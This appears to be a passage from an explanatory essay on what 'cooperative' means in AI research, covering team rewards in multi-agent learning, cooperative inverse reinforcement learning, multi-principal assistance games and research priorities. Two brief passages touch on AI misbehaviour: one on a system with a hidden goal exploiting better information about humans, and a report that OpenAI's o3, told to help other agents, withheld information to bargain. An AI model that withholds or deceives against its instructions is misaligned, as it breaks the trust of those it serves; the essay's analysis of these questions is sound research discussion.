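2. Each agent receives a blurred reading of who shares with whom, and some agents' readings are more blurred than others'.
3. An agent that can't tell whether its co-player is a partner has to judge by what the co-player does.
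4. After training, the agents play the original game, with no sharing and no uncertainty.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained only on their own rewards ended up defecting. Agents trained with Baker's method learned to cooperate with each other, and defected more against a co-player that always defected than against one that always cooperated. In another version, where partners always shared rewards almost equally and every agent knew for certain who its partners were, reciprocity never emerged. Such an agent can cooperate with its partners and defect against everyone else without paying attention to anyone's behaviour. Agents in ordinary team games also know who is on their side.

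Yet agents with a team reward sometimes do cooperate with outsiders. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, divided 30 agents into teams whose members received the team's average reward. The program paired agents at random, within and across teams, and told each one which team its co-player belonged to. Cooperating lowered an agent's own payoff by 1 and raised its co-player's by b. With five teams of six and b = 2, the agents cooperated with teammates and defected against outsiders. With b = 5, they learned to cooperate with both groups.

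This was more cooperation than the payoffs of a single round predict. Radke and colleagues calculated that an agent that doesn't know its co-player's team should cooperate only if the probability that they are teammates is at least 2/(b + 1). For b = 5, this threshold is 1/3, but only one pairing in five was between teammates. In Clean Up, six agents also earned more in two teams of three, or three teams of two, than when all six shared their reward.

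A team reward therefore does not necessarily make agents hostile to everyone else. But Radke and colleagues' agents had practised with the other teams for a million episodes, in games where both sides could gain. Radke and colleagues describe Capture the Flag and hide-and-seek as zero-sum between the teams, so agents trained on those games had no chance to learn that helping the other side could benefit their own.

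### A human and a robot with one reward

The word "cooperative" also appears in the name of an influential proposal for making AI systems serve their users. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out what reward someone is pursuing from how they behave. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a game between a human and a robot, usually called CIRL:

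1. Chance draws a starting state and a parameter θ, which describes what the human wants.
2. The human learns θ. The robot knows only how likely each value was.
3. At every step, both see the state and choose actions.
4. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ, and each sees what the other did.

The robot should aim to satisfy the human's wishes rather than copy them. If the human wants coffee, the robot should aim for the human to have coffee, not to drink it itself. Since both players receive the human's reward, the best pair of policies is by definition the best for the human.

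"Cooperative" therefore has its shared-reward meaning in this game, which assumes that the human and the robot have no conflict of interest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this when they contrast their model with the economics of employment, where employees have desires of their own and employers must offer incentives. In AI, they write, "misalignment arises entirely from the information asymmetry" between the human and the robot.

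Closing that gap in information can be difficult. In one of their examples, the human first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.

If the human ignores the robot, the best choice is to make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that expects this will conclude only that θ is above 1/2, estimate it at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8, for a total of 47.84. If the human instead makes one item of each kind, the robot concludes that the human has little preference between them and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. The human gives up 0.04 in the first step to gain 3.2 in the second, so doing the task as well as possible can be a poor way to teach it.

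The game is also easier to solve than most Dec-POMDPs, because θ is the only private information. An imaginary coordinator that tells the human what to do for each θ faces a single-agent problem with one hidden state for each combination of world state and θ. But with three human actions and 20 possible values of θ, the coordinator has to choose from 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, rules for the human alone. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential growth by using the fact that the human has full information. Its method also works for humans who aren't perfectly rational. In the larger problems the method could solve, the human taught and the robot interpreted the human's actions as teaching.

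Another difficulty is that several pairs of policies may be equally good, and the human and the robot must settle on the same pair. Boutilier had described this problem for teams in general, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left it for later work.

CIRL is a convincing account of what a helpful robot should do when it doesn't know its user's wishes, but it can't show that a particular trained system is such a robot. The argument that only information is missing assumes that the designer can give the system the human's reward as its goal. Developers of language models, for example, cannot simply inspect their models to find out what goals they have. If a system has a different goal, better information about the human might only help it achieve that goal.

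### Several humans

A robot that serves several people who want different things can't share everyone's reward. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), the robot maximizes a combination of the humans' rewards, such as their sum, while each human maximizes only their own. The game is then "no longer fully cooperative", and the humans have a reason to misrepresent what they want.

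The paperclip robot can illustrate this. Suppose it serves Ann, whose θ is 0.6, and Bob, whose θ is 0.4, and maximizes the sum of their rewards. If both are honest, it makes 50 of each item, which is worth 50 to each of them. If Ann pretends to care only about paperclips, the robot makes 90 paperclips, worth 54 to Ann and 36 to Bob. If Bob also pretends to care only about staples, it returns to 50 of each. Suppose too that exaggerating costs 1, because it means making things one doesn't really want:

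| | Bob is honest | Bob exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann is honest** | 50, 50 | 36, 53 |
| **Ann exaggerates** | 53, 36 | 49, 49 |

The two people are in a prisoner's dilemma. The robot has no interests of its own and serves them both as well as it can, but each of them does better by misleading it.

No rule for combining preferences fully solves the problem. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to the case where the humans' demonstrations matter little compared with what the robot does afterwards. If the robot's rule involves no chance, only two kinds of rule give every human a strategy that is best whatever the others do. One kind allows only two possible outcomes, and the other lets a single human decide.

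The incentive to mislead also depends on the preferences of the other people involved. Fickinger and colleagues simulated a grid world in which a robot learned from two people, and calculated how one of them should behave towards it. An honest demonstration was best when the two people's preferences overlapped, but a misleading one was better when their preferences had nothing in common.

Increasing the penalty for dishonesty helps. In the example, exaggerating stops being worthwhile against an honest partner once the penalty exceeds 4, and against anyone once it exceeds 14. A later paper with the same main title, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), builds on this idea. The humans first work for themselves while the robot watches, and then the robot acts for all of them. If the humans earn a large enough share of the total reward by their own work,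 misleading the robot would lose them too much reward, so their work reveals what they want. This solution only works if the robot leaves enough of the work to the humans, which limits its use for systems that people want because they would do nearly everything.

### Which research should come first

People who agree on the two meanings can still disagree about which kind of cooperation deserves more research. The Cooperative AI Foundation prioritizes mixed-motive settings. It considers the problems in these settings especially important and difficult, and expects commercial incentives to drive much of the work on teams. Andrew Critch, a co-author of the later paper on robots with several principals, doubted in 2020 that research on teams would contribute much to existential safety, which means preventing human extinction and comparable catastrophes.

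The prisoner's dilemma shows why companies might invest more in teams than in cooperation between agents with separate interests. A company that owns both players gains 2 each time it switches one from defecting to cooperating. If it owns only one player, it loses 1 by the same switch, while the other player's owner gains 3. The argument has limits, since companies also profit from contracts and lasting relationships with other companies. But they have little reason to pay for benefits that go mostly to others, so outside funding is likely to make more difference to the second kind of cooperation.

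Researchers who study teams can reply that they have openly used "cooperative" to mean a shared reward since the 1990s. This is a good answer to the charge that they mislead their colleagues, since Du and colleagues, for instance, define the shared reward in symbols. It is a weaker answer to the charge that they mislead the public, who rarely see the definition alongside the word. The long use of this meaning also doesn't show that results about teams apply to parties with interests of their own.

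They can also point out that warehouses, traffic systems and groups of language-model agents need teamwork, and that a team can do harm by failing at its common task, even without conflict among its members. This is a sound reason to do the research, though not a reason for a foundation to fund what companies would pay for anyway. Some of the results should also be useful when interests conflict. Du and colleagues list several difficulties that both branches share, such as learning while others are learning and working with unfamiliar partners. With mixed motives, an agent must also work out whom it can trust and resist attempts to exploit it, and practice within a team gives it no reason to learn to do either.

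A more fundamental reply is that designers could build agents that care about one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation accepts that AI agents need not be as self-interested as the players in game theory, but answers that developers have financial reasons to make them strategic and hard to exploit. The idea of building caring agents is strongest when one developer's model acts for many customers, because that developer could train it to give weight to the people on both sides of a deal. But a customer who wants a low price may then switch to a competitor with a tougher negotiator. Baker's objection also applies, since agents that always cooperate need some way to deal with those that don't. Caring agents may reduce conflict, but someone still has to study what happens when they meet agents built by people with other priorities.

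The Foundation also describes current language models as accommodating and not very strategic, and expects this to change. OpenAI's o3 already doesn't fit that description. It was instructed to help other agents, but withheld information from them to bargain with.

Anyone concerned with conflict between separately owned systems therefore has strong reason to put mixed-motive research first. Team research may still have value for safety, but success in it is weak evidence about such conflicts.

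### Questions to ask about a claim

Suppose that a manufacturer advertises its harvesting robots as cooperative. A farmer could ask:

- Who receives which reward? If each robot's reward is the farm's total crop, the claim is about teamwork on that farm. Unless the neighbours' crops count too, the robots have no direct reason to leave the neighbours anything.
- Who could gain by defecting? If no robot could, the tests can't have shown restraint. If a robot could have earned more by stripping the plants on a shared boundary and didn't, that may be restraint, or the robot may never have discovered that it could.
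- Who were the partners in the tests? Copies of the same robot, robots from other training runs, people and robots that try to exploit their partners test different things.
- Who owns the robots, and who can change them? A single owner can correct a conflict between its robots by changing their rewards. If there are several owners, would each of them keep a cooperative robot when a greedier one would bring in more fruit?
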